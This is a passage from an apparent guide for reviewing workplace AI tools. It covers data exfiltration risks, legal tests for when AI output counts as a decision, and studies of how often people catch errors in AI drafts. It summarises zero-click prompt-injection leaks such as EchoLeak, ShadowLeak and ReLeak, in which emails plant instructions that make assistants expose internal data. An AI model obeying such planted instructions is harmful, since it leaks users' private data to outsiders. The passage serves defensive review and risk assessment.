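A tool can pass all these tests for changing and sending and still do serious damage, because a tool that can read data can expose it if there is any route out. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office software. The security firm Aim Security found it in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reports in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that an outsider could use an email to make Copilot expose internal emails, spreadsheets and chats without the recipient clicking on anything.

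The leak didn't require permission to edit a file or send an email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as a combination of an outsider's email, access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in what it retrieved, and an outgoing request that could carry data. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

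Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. According to Goldman, it tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Customers couldn't have repaired the service themselves, but if they had known about the flaw, they could have limited what Copilot could read or stopped using it.

Removing any one part of that combination should prevent this kind of leak. For most drafting tools, the outgoing route is the easiest part to remove. Tool A has to read strangers' complaints and customers' order histories, and nobody can guarantee that its model will ignore every planted instruction. But it doesn't need to load anything from an outside website to draft a reply.

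Blocking outgoing traffic at the company's own firewall may not be enough. Researchers demonstrated a similar leak, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it had access to a Gmail inbox and the web. They succeeded every time in repeated controlled tests. The data left from the vendor's servers, so monitoring on the company's network and computers could have missed it. NIST's scheme accurately classes this kind of agent as read-only, but that label does not indicate the risk of a leak.

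A reviewer also cannot rely entirely on the vendor's description of its safeguards. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through email, again without a click. In this case, a documented block on outgoing traffic had failed. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November 2026 and that the researchers knew of no real attacks.

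These cases show that such leaks are possible but not how often they happen, because researchers found all of them and none has a known victim. Aim's researchers spent about three months analysing Copilot, so a reviewer with four hours won't find a flaw like EchoLeak. The reviewer can instead assume that an undiscovered flaw exists and reduce what it could expose. Anthropic similarly tells customers that its defences against prompt injection are no guarantee, and urges care over which data, software tools and permissions an agent gets. The reviewer also needs the list of what the tool can read to decide, separately, how much the sensitivity of that data should raise the tool's risk level.

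### The inventories for Tools A and B

The reviewer's inventory for the retailer's two assistive tools might look like this:

| | Tool A (drafts replies) | Tool B (checks expenses) |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors | Complaint system, order database | Expense system, receipt store, company policy |
| Permissions | Read | Read |
| Credentials | The logged-in employee's | Its own account |
| Data egress paths | Model provider; images in the side window | Model provider |
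| Memory | None between complaints | Last 90 days of flags, to spot duplicates |
| Output goes to | Employee, then customer | Finance staff, on an internal page |

Every attempt to make Tool A send, refund or change anything fails, so it is assistive-only. The reviewer also finds that Tool A can open any customer's orders because it uses the employee's credentials. The developer should restrict it to the customer whose complaint is open. The side window also loads images from outside addresses, which a drafting tool doesn't need, so the developer should turn that off. The only remaining route in the inventory for data to leave is to the model provider, and the retailer can cover that in its contract.

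Tool B also passes. Its main weakness is that receipts come from outside the company and can contain planted text. If such text causes Tool B to miss a false claim, the claim stays off the morning list and finance staff approve it in a batch. The retailer then pays a false claim, even though Tool B has not changed or leaked anything. No permission setting prevents this, so the retailer has to test whether Tool B still flags false claims when the receipts contain planted text.

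Suppose the reviewer had found that Tool B delivers its list by email. The finance team thinks of this as a notification, but the connector can send to any address. The reviewer uses Tool B's credentials to email a test mailbox outside the company, and the message arrives. Tool B is an acting system because it has the technical means to send messages, even though the vendor replies that its instructions tell it to write only to the finance team. It also reads every employee's claims along with text from strangers, and could send that data outside the company.

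The simplest remedy is to remove the mail connector and have a separate, non-AI program post the list on the internal page. Tool B would then be assistive-only again, and the change would probably take far less time than the 40 hours of a full review. The retailer could instead configure the mail server so that Tool B's account can email only the finance team. Tool B could then no longer email outsiders, but it would still be sending messages. The reviewer could consider this limit when setting the risk level, but should still list Tool B as an acting system. Otherwise, if an administrator later widened the limit, the inventory would still say that Tool B can't send anything.

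## When a draft or a recommendation counts as part of a decision

Tools A and B can't change anything themselves, but people act on what they produce. If Tool A drafts a refusal to a refund request, an employee may send it without considering whether the customer deserved the money. After establishing what a tool can do, the reviewer's second test is how much its output influences a decision about a person, whether an employee or the tool carries out that decision.

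A manager has 200 applications for one job and an AI tool that can only read them. The tool could convert the applications to a common format, summarise each one, score them, or show the manager only the 20 it rates highest. The manager chooses whom to interview in all four versions, but in the last one the tool has in effect rejected 180 people, because the manager never opens their applications. A permission inventory would list the same read-only access for all four.

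The Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, updated its guidance on workplace AI in August 2026. According to Collab365 Spaces' *AI controls should match workplace decision risk* (2026), the guidance ties safeguards to the sensitivity of the data, the system's autonomy, how close the system is to a decision, and how significant that decision is. The last two are easy to confuse. A tool that draws the winner of an office raffle is very close to a decision, but the decision hardly matters. Dismissing someone is a serious decision, but a tool that only corrects the spelling in dismissal letters is far from it.

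Several governments have had to define how close a system must be to a decision to count as part of it, and their definitions differ. Most of their rules don't bind a private retailer, but its reviewers can borrow the wording and examples.

### Any contribution to a decision

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which applies to federal departments, has a very broad scope. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it covers systems that "make or assist an officer in making an administrative decision". An administrative decision is one with "the potential to affect legal rights, privileges or interests". The directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision.

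The directive covers a tool that summarises a client's information so that an officer can determine eligibility for a programme, but not one that summarises an unclassified news article for the officer's team, even though the same chatbot could write both summaries. Drafting documents is out of scope only where the draft affects nobody's rights, privileges or interests, so a sponsor can't avoid the directive by calling a tool a drafting aid.

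The scope of the Canadian directive depends mainly on whether a system replaces or assists judgement, rather than on whether it can act. If regulations limit a programme to people aged 18 or over, a system that automatically turns away a 17-year-old is out of scope, because applying the age limit takes no judgement. A tool that only writes a summary for an officer to read is in scope, because it assists the officer's judgement.

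A drawback of this approach is that it covers some very modest aids. The guide's list of covered activities includes presenting information from multiple sources to an officer, which could describe a good search page. Canada limits the burden by scaling the requirements for each system to its score on an impact assessment, so a system that is in scope doesn't automatically face a heavy process.

### How much weight the output carries

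The US government uses a narrower test. Under OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be on a listed matter, such as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit or employment. Requirements for high-impact AI include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring and a route for appeals.

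If a caseworker in a federal housing programme usually follows a tool's recommendation to refuse an application, the tool would be high-impact. It probably wouldn't be if it only found the relevant regulation and the caseworker worked out the answer from the file. OMB confirms in a footnote that AI can be part of a sensitive decision process without its output being a principal basis for the result. Human oversight doesn't determine whether a tool is high-impact.

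OMB's wording is "a principal basis", so an output can qualify even if the caseworker also relies heavily on something else. But OMB gives no method for measuring how much an output contributed, and two honest officials could disagree about the same tool.

New York City tried to define more exactly when a tool's output counts as part of a decision. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to get an independent bias audit of certain hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules narrow that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

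If an employer gives an AI score 34% of the weight, an interview 33% and work experience 33%, the law covers the tool. If the employer moves one percentage point from the score to the interview, the law no longer covers it, unless the employer also uses the score to overrule people. Applicants would hardly notice the difference. The precise rule is easier to apply than OMB's, but employers can also see exactly how to stay outside it.

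EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments. A lender refused a person a loan after receiving such a score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing the score is itself a decision restricted by that law if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

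The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU judges were also concerned that, if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the lender to explain a score that the lender hadn't calculated and might not understand.

After SCHUFA, whether a score counts as a decision depends on what its users do with it, so an organisation cannot tell from the software alone. It can check how often staff depart from a tool's recommendations. If they followed 99 of the last 100, they may be relying on it heavily, although a tool that was nearly always right would produce the same figure. These figures don't exist before a tool goes into use, so any test based on how heavily staff rely on it is hard to apply in a first review.

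### What kind of task the tool performs

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, avoids some of this difficulty by starting with the purpose of the system. The provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system or has it developed, must classify it before selling it or putting it into service. For an organisation's internal tools, the steps set out in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are roughly these:

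1. **Purpose.** The provider checks whether the system is meant for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as evaluating job candidates or assessing eligibility for public benefits. A system with no listed use is not high-risk under this part of the Act.
2. **Exemption.** Article 6(3) exempts a system with a listed use if it performs a "narrow procedural task", improves the result of human work that is already complete, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter, or performs a preparatory task.
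3. **Profiling.** The exemption is unavailable if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, health or reliability.
4. **Combination.** If several modules together materially influence a decision about someone, the provider must treat them as one system. This includes agents that work together.

Small differences in what a tool does can change whether it is exempt. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has chosen is exempt, but it loses the exemption if it chooses the qualifications itself, because those choices affect who can get the job. A tool that sorts the documents in a visa file into fixed folders qualifies for the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but not if it also labels some documents "less useful".

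It also matters whether the tool is used before or after the decision. A writing assistant that polishes a manager's promotion report is exempt if the manager has already decided on the recommendation and ratings. If the manager gives it rough notes before deciding, the assistant might produce very similar text, but it could influence whether the employee gets promoted.

The Commission and Canada reach opposite results on summaries. The Commission's draft guidelines exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official must first review the relevant information in the reports. In Canada, a summary of client information for an eligibility decision is in scope. The EU condition is sensible in principle but hard to apply, because people use summaries to avoid reading the originals. If officials still read the reports, the tool saves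 them little time. If they stop, the exemption is no longer justified, and the provider may never find out.

The European Commission warns that a provider can't make a system low-risk merely by adding a requirement for human involvement. In the chapter on general principles, the Commission explains that a provider also can't rely on terms of service that exclude high-risk uses if the provider's sales material promotes them. An organisation that buys a general-purpose chatbot and sets it up to rank job applicants may itself take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the intended purpose.

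These interpretations could still change. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even then they won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

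The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the start date for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were delayed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the EU Council's final approval at the end of June. The amendment gives organisations more time, but a tool that ranks job applicants already affects them in the same way it will in 2027.

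### Whether the user can check the reasoning

Medicine has the longest experience with software that only advises. Since 2016, US law has excluded some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let a health professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the recommendation. It also must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace.

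Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives examples of software inside and outside device regulation. Software that warns a doctor about a known interaction between two drugs can be outside it, since the doctor can look up the interaction. Software that analyses a patient's data and raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is a device. A doctor responding to an emergency alarm has little time to work out the reasoning behind it.

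In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its 2022 guidance, which favoured software that offered a list of options over software that gave one answer. The agency now doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions. This seems reasonable, because one recommendation with a clear explanation is easier to check than three with no explanation.

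The FDA's condition is useful outside medicine because a reviewer can assess it before anyone uses the tool. The reviewer can check whether the tool shows its sources, whether employees can open them, and whether their workload leaves time to do so. These checks don't establish whether employees will catch the tool's errors, and the evidence on that is much less reassuring.

### What happens when organisations classify themselves

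The organisation that wants to use or sell the tool is usually the one that applies all these tests. The best evidence of how well this works comes from Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

Those numbers don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used AI in hiring, and others may have decided that their tools didn't "substantially assist" decisions. An employer that decides this doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell it apart from one that ignores the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

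The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work. State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective". According to a Comptroller newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits.

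The 17 instances are potential violations, and neither the study nor the audit shows how many employers deliberately understated their tools' influence. But the gap between 17 and one shows that the result depends heavily on who checks and how thoroughly. An organisation whose reviewers read only what sponsors write on the form should expect to miss problems in the same way.

Self-reporting also causes problems within government. A separate state audit in 2026 covered New York City's reliance on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city's technology office responded that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting or just more tools.

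US federal agencies also apply the "principal basis" test to their own systems. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, compared several agencies' plans and found quite different processes. The Department of Homeland Security has its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, and the General Services Administration has a safety team that reviews possible high-impact uses. The much smaller Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing its procedure. Langevin worries that the protection people get will depend on an agency's resources. Protection could also vary between departments of one company if each classified its own tools.

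M-25-21 includes a check on self-classification. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including screening job applicants and detecting benefit fraud. An official who decides that a tool in one of these categories doesn't meet the definition must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, and the agency must publish a summary of its reasons. Similarly, a provider that uses the AI Act's Article 6(3) exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

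Local Law 144 does not require employers to keep a record when they judge a tool to be out of scope. An internal review process should require a written record whenever someone decides that a tool has little influence. The record should identify the decision the tool contributes to, what its users look at besides the output, and who made the judgement. It would take perhaps ten minutes to write, and a later reviewer could check it against what staff do.

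### Tools A and B under four tests

The retailer can apply the tests to its own tools by treating customers and employees as the people a decision affects. The AI Act could bind the retailer directly if it operates in the EU, but the other three tests come from sources that don't bind it.

| Test | Tool A (drafts replies) | Tool B (checks expenses) |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada:** does it assist a decision affecting someone's rights or interests? | Yes, if the draft proposes a refund, replacement or refusal | Yes |
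| **M-25-21:** is the output a principal basis for a decision with a listed, significant effect? | Probably not, because of the subject | Probably not, unless flags lead to discipline |
| **AI Act:** does it have a listed use, with no exemption? | No listed use | Probably no listed use if it only protects company money; probably high-risk if it judges employees |
| **FDA:** can the user check the basis for the output? | Yes | Yes for flagged claims, no for the rest |

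Tool A meets the Canadian test because a refund decision affects the customer's interests and the draft suggests what to decide. A draft that only apologises for a late parcel wouldn't count. Tool A doesn't meet the test in M-25-21 because a refund from a shop isn't among the interests on OMB's list. The employee's control over the reply wouldn't be enough to exclude it, since a busy employee might send every draft unedited, making the draft the main basis for the decision. The AI Act also leaves Tool A out, because Annex III doesn't mention customer complaints.

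Tool B is harder to classify. The Canadian guide includes examining a financial transaction to estimate the probability of fraud, and it counts federal employees among the people the directive protects. A flag could also delay repayment to an employee who put $900 of travel on a personal credit card. But finance staff investigate each flagged claim and can see the reasons, so the flag alone probably isn't a principal basis for rejecting it.

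The claims that Tool B doesn't flag are different because finance staff approve them in batches, so the absence of a flag is the main reason the retailer pays. The staff have no explanation to check, because Tool B gives reasons only for the claims it flags. OMB recognises this kind of influence by including cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action" among the ways risks can arise. If Tool B misses a false claim, the retailer loses money, but no employee's rights are at stake. If a similar tool selected which safety complaints a manager should read, a missed complaint could harm employees.

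Whether Annex III of the AI Act covers Tool B depends on why the retailer uses it. Annex III covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour, and the Commission's draft counts compliance with workplace rules as behaviour. But the draft excludes systems that an employer uses purely to protect property and company assets, which fairly describes checking receipts for false claims.

Suppose the human resources department asks for a monthly list of employees with more than five flags, to use in appraisals. The tool would still be read-only, so a reviewer who looked only at permissions would have no reason to reassess it. But the retailer would now be using it to judge employees, which would probably make it high-risk under the AI Act. If it rated each employee's reliability, it would also be profiling them and couldn't use an exemption. Under M-25-21, OMB presumes that recommending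 disciplinary action is a high-impact use.

The AI Act also distinguishes between tools that work the same way but deal with different subjects. The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that flags irregularities in benefit applications for an official to investigate. That system does almost exactly what Tool B does, but a delayed sickness benefit could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

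### Choosing between a broad and a narrow test

One advantage of the broad test is that a reviewer needs few facts to apply it. It is fairly easy to establish that Tool A helps with refund decisions, but much harder to establish how much. Sponsors also have less room to argue, because a tool stays in scope even if a person makes the final decision.

However, a broad test can take too much reviewer time if every tool it covers gets a full review. In the earlier example of 100 requests and 2,000 available hours, the three-level process needed 1,880 hours, and 70 requests got a light review of four hours each. Suppose 20 of those 70 tools assist with a decision about a person in some minor way, such as finding the right policy for a manager. Giving each of them a 40-hour review instead would add 720 hours, bringing the total to 2,600, which is 600 more than reviewers have. Sponsors would also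 learn to avoid the full review by leaving the word "decision" off the form.

A narrow test avoids that, but it depends on how people will use the output, which the sponsor controls and the reviewer can't yet observe. A sponsor can describe a ranking as "one input among many", and that may be true in the first week, but after six months the manager may be inviting the top five without looking at anyone else. New York's experience suggests that few outsiders would notice the change.

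The better arrangement uses the broad test to select tools for a closer look and the narrower tests to set how much review they get. The intake form can include questions about whether the output concerns a particular person and what someone will decide after reading it. If the answers show that the tool contributes to a decision, the reviewer asks what the user would do without the output, whether they can check its basis, and which cases they will never open because of it. At half an hour per tool, these questions would take ten hours for the 20 tools. The reviewer could then exempt some tools from further review and record the reason in writing. Examples include a tool that converts file formats or one that corrects the grammar of a finished decision.

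The questions can also lead to a better design. The retailer could require the employee to choose "refund", "replace" or "decline" before Tool A drafts anything. The tool would then affect the wording much more than the outcome, like the assistant that polishes finished promotion reports. The department would save less time than it hoped, because the employee would have to read the complaint and the order history first. If the department objects that this defeats the tool's purpose, it was expecting Tool A to help make the decision, and the reviewer should assess the tool on that basis.

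## How reliably people catch errors in AI drafts

If Tool A drafts a reply that promises a refund the customer isn't entitled to, the employee is supposed to notice before sending it. The case for giving Tool A a light review depends on the catch rate, which is the share of wrong drafts that a person corrects or discards before anyone relies on them. Researchers usually measure it by planting errors and counting how many get through, and most of the recent experiments involve doctors.

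### Experiments with doctors

In the experiment closest to Tool A, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to answer 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the wrong drafts on average, and each one got past at least 13 of the 20. Only one physician fixed all four. Medical Economics reports that some of the errors had serious safety implications. Even so, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

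The study was small, with 20 people and four errors, and physicians may be less careful when no real patient is involved. But more than a fifth of the drafts were wrong, which gave the physicians many chances to become suspicious. Someone who sees one bad draft in 50 might miss a larger share of the errors.

Catch rates also vary with the task and the person. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects other published figures on how well people notice missing information. In one study, clinicians with the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words, an easier task, and their individual scores ranged from 42% to 92%, and two employees using Tool A could differ just as much.

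Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%; after adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of their cases had faulty advice, the gap on those cases was probably nearer 28 points.

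Experience helps more, but even very experienced reviewers can be wrong more than half the time when the AI is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

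### When a tool that makes mistakes still helps

Neither of those two studies compares wrong advice with no advice, and a tool that is sometimes wrong can still improve people's work overall. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food assistance rules. Those who worked alone got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers set its accuracy at levels from 53% to 100%.

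Even the least accurate chatbots, which were right 53% to 73% of the time, raised caseworkers' scores by 8 percentage points. The most accurate raised them by 27. To isolate the effect of a wrong suggestion, Gosciak and colleagues looked at 35 questions that some caseworkers had seen with one:

| Caseworkers' accuracy | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 75% | 85% | 30% |
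| Hard questions | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 questions | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On hard questions, a correct suggestion adds about 45 points and a wrong one subtracts about 9, so a chatbot helps on average if it is right more than about 17% of the time. On easy questions, a correct suggestion adds only 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 45, so the chatbot helps on average only if it is right more than about 81% of the time. The 81% figure is rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy. The difference still matters for Tool A because most complaints are probably routine, and a wrong draft would then replace a correct answer that an experienced employee already knew.

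The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They also ignored some good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

### What makes checking easier

People seem to do better when they can compare the output with something independent. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial, law students completed six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview model, with Vincent AI (which bases its answers on legal sources it retrieves), or with no AI. Michigan Law (2025) reports that AI considerably improved work quality on four of the six tasks. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations (invented facts or cases) as work done without AI, and fewer than work done with o1-preview. The trial measured the finished work, so it doesn't show whether Vincent made fewer errors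 or the students caught more of them.

Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. For Tool A, this suggests showing the employee the order record and the relevant paragraph of the refund policy. A fluent explanation of why the customer deserves a refund might make a wrong draft more persuasive.

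Doctors who see the patient themselves have independent evidence to check an AI draft against. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't. They found no significant difference in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans, which suggests that the physicians weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. But the notes could also have been similar because the chatbot mostly agreed with the physicians. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial doesn't show how often physicians catch them.

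Programmers can run a draft to see whether it works. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 people who program with AI. About 73% checked AI-written code by running it, and only 25% said they read every line first. All but one had at some point accepted code that turned out to have a subtle bug, though most programmers could say the same of code written by colleagues. The more useful result is that people who read carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53), although both measures are self-reported.

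Skill isn't complete protection either. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes research by Daniel Schwarcz in which law students who used AI to pull together legal materials were later better at applying the rules without it. But when students used AI to revise their work, the stronger writers sometimes ended up with a worse result. The suggested causes include fatigue and time pressure, which are both common in customer service departments.

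### Harm from drafts and advice alone

Courts provide the largest collection of real failures to catch errors in AI drafts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year even though courts were punishing people for them. A chatbot that only drafts can't file anything, so a lawyer or self-represented litigant usually submitted the document. The count doesn't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many people found and removed fabricated citations before filing.

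A large firm with its own quality checks can also miss errors in work prepared with AI. In October 2025, Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after a university researcher pointed out that it cited works that don't exist. Deloitte had used a language model to help prepare the report. Neither the firm nor the department that published the report had caught the errors.

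In the March 2026 incident at Meta, the faulty advice exposed company and user data to employees for almost two hours, according to a report from The Verge in the AI Incident Database. People usually ask for advice because they don't know the answer, so they may struggle to notice when the advice is wrong.

A second AI model can catch some errors that people miss. When Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs, GPT-5 found 84% of them, but roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, judging from its overall score. Models are weaker at noticing what is missing. Fox and colleagues removed one fact from each medical note in a test of AI checkers. Asking a model to judge the note barely worked. Having it list the facts from the consultation and look for each one in the note worked better, but the best version still found only 37% of the omissions.

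### How many errors get through

The number of errors that reach customers depends on how many drafts there are, how many are wrong and how many of those the staff catch:

**errors passed on = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

Suppose that Tool A writes 400 drafts a day and 2% of them are wrong, which makes eight wrong drafts. If employees catch 60%, then 400 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 3.2 errors a day get through. With other catch rates, and 250 working days a year, the results are:

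| Catch rate | Errors passed on per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 200 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 800 |
| 50% | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 33% | 5.4 | 1,340 |
| 0% | 8.0 | 2,000 |

Biro's physicians caught about 33% of errors. If the retailer's employees catch the same share, it will send about 1,340 wrong replies a year, nearly seven times as many as if they caught 90%.

The 2% error rate is an assumption, and the real rate could be much higher. Fox and colleagues report an audit of 565 notes written by three commercial AI products for doctors, which found at least one verified failure in 31% of the notes. A medical note is longer than a reply to a complaint and has more room for errors, so the retailer should count errors in its own drafts instead of using that figure.

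The formula also leaves out a probable link between the error rate and the catch rate. If a new model halves Tool A's error rate to 1% but employees check less carefully and catch only 20% of errors, the retailer still passes on 3.2 errors a day.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this effect mathematically. If an error takes κ minutes to find on average, a person who checks for V minutes has a 1 − e^(−V/κ) chance of finding it. Checking is worth the time only while the error rate is above κ/(c − R), where c is the loss from a missed error, measured in minutes of work, and R is the number of minutes it takes to fix a caught one. In Lijo's example, κ is 5, c is 600 and R is 10, so the threshold is about 0.85%.

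With those numbers and Tool A's 2% error rate, an employee who knew the true rate would spend 4.3 minutes checking each draft and catch about 58% of the errors. About 3.4 of the eight errors a day would still get through, and checking all 400 drafts would take almost 29 hours of staff time a day. An employee who thought the error rate was 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate, wouldn't check at all, because 0.2% is below the threshold. All eight errors would then reach customers.

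In this model, a better tool makes careful employees faster but doesn't reduce the errors they pass on until its error rate falls below the threshold. Making errors easier to find immediately reduces the number they pass on, which is another reason to put the order record and the refund policy next to the draft. Lijo tested some of the predictions, but only on AI reviewers, and nobody has shown that people follow the same equations. When told that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

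The retailer also has to consider how many errors employees make without Tool A. If they get 0.5% of replies wrong when they write them unaided, they make two errors a day, so Tool A adds only 1.2 a day at a 60% catch rate. Suppose it also saves three minutes per reply, or 1,200 minutes a day. By Lijo's method, Tool A is worth using if each extra error takes less than 1,000 minutes of work to put right. At a 33% catch rate, the limit falls to about 360 minutes. A wrongly promised $20 refund is far below that limit, but a wrong answer about whether a product is safe could be far above it.

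### Measuring how well people check

An organisation can measure how its own staff check AI output instead of relying on studies of doctors. IMDA recommends regular audits of human oversight, and its May 2026 framework added override rates and response times as measures to guard against automation bias. The override rate is the share of outputs that people change or reject. Both measures are easy to collect if the software logs what staff do, but they are also easy to misread.

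A low override rate can come from a good tool or from careless checking, as two invented departments show:

| | Good tool, careful staff | Poor tool, careless staff |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per day | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong drafts | 4 (1%) | 24 (6%) |
| Caught and overridden | 3.6 (90%) | 3.6 (15%) |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors passed on | 0.4 | 20.4 |

A manager who saw only the override rate couldn't tell the two departments apart, even though one passes on about 50 times as many errors as the other. The caseworker experiment suggests this could happen in practice. Caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions, and their agreement rate didn't differ significantly between good and bad chatbots.

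A high override rate is ambiguous too, since staff may be rejecting correct drafts or only adjusting the tone. The retailer should count changes to facts, amounts and outcomes separately from changes to wording. A trend is also more informative than a single figure. If staff changed the facts in 5% of drafts in March and 1% in September, and nobody improved Tool A in the meantime, they are probably checking less.

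Response times mainly help identify drafts that nobody read. An employee who sends a 200-word reply four seconds after it appears can't have checked it. A long delay proves little, because the employee may have been on the phone. Even a normal reading time doesn't guarantee good judgement. Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, yet wrong suggestions still misled them.

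The retailer can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors. It could create test customers, submit invented complaints in their names and prepare the drafts in advance, some correct and some wrong. If an employee sends a wrong reply, it goes to a test mailbox. Staff should know that tests take place, but not which complaints are tests.

The planted errors should include missing information, such as a reply that leaves out the deadline for returning a product. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The best system found 71, and the seven errors that no system found were all omissions. A test with only false statements could overstate how reliably people catch errors. The test also needs correct drafts, because an employee who rejects every draft would catch every error.

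A small test gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If employees catch 18 of 30 planted errors, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. For Tool A, that means between 2.0 and 4.6 missed errors a day. With 60 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%. At one planted error per working day, 100 would take about five months. Planting them faster could spoil the test, since employees who keep finding mistakes will start to look harder.

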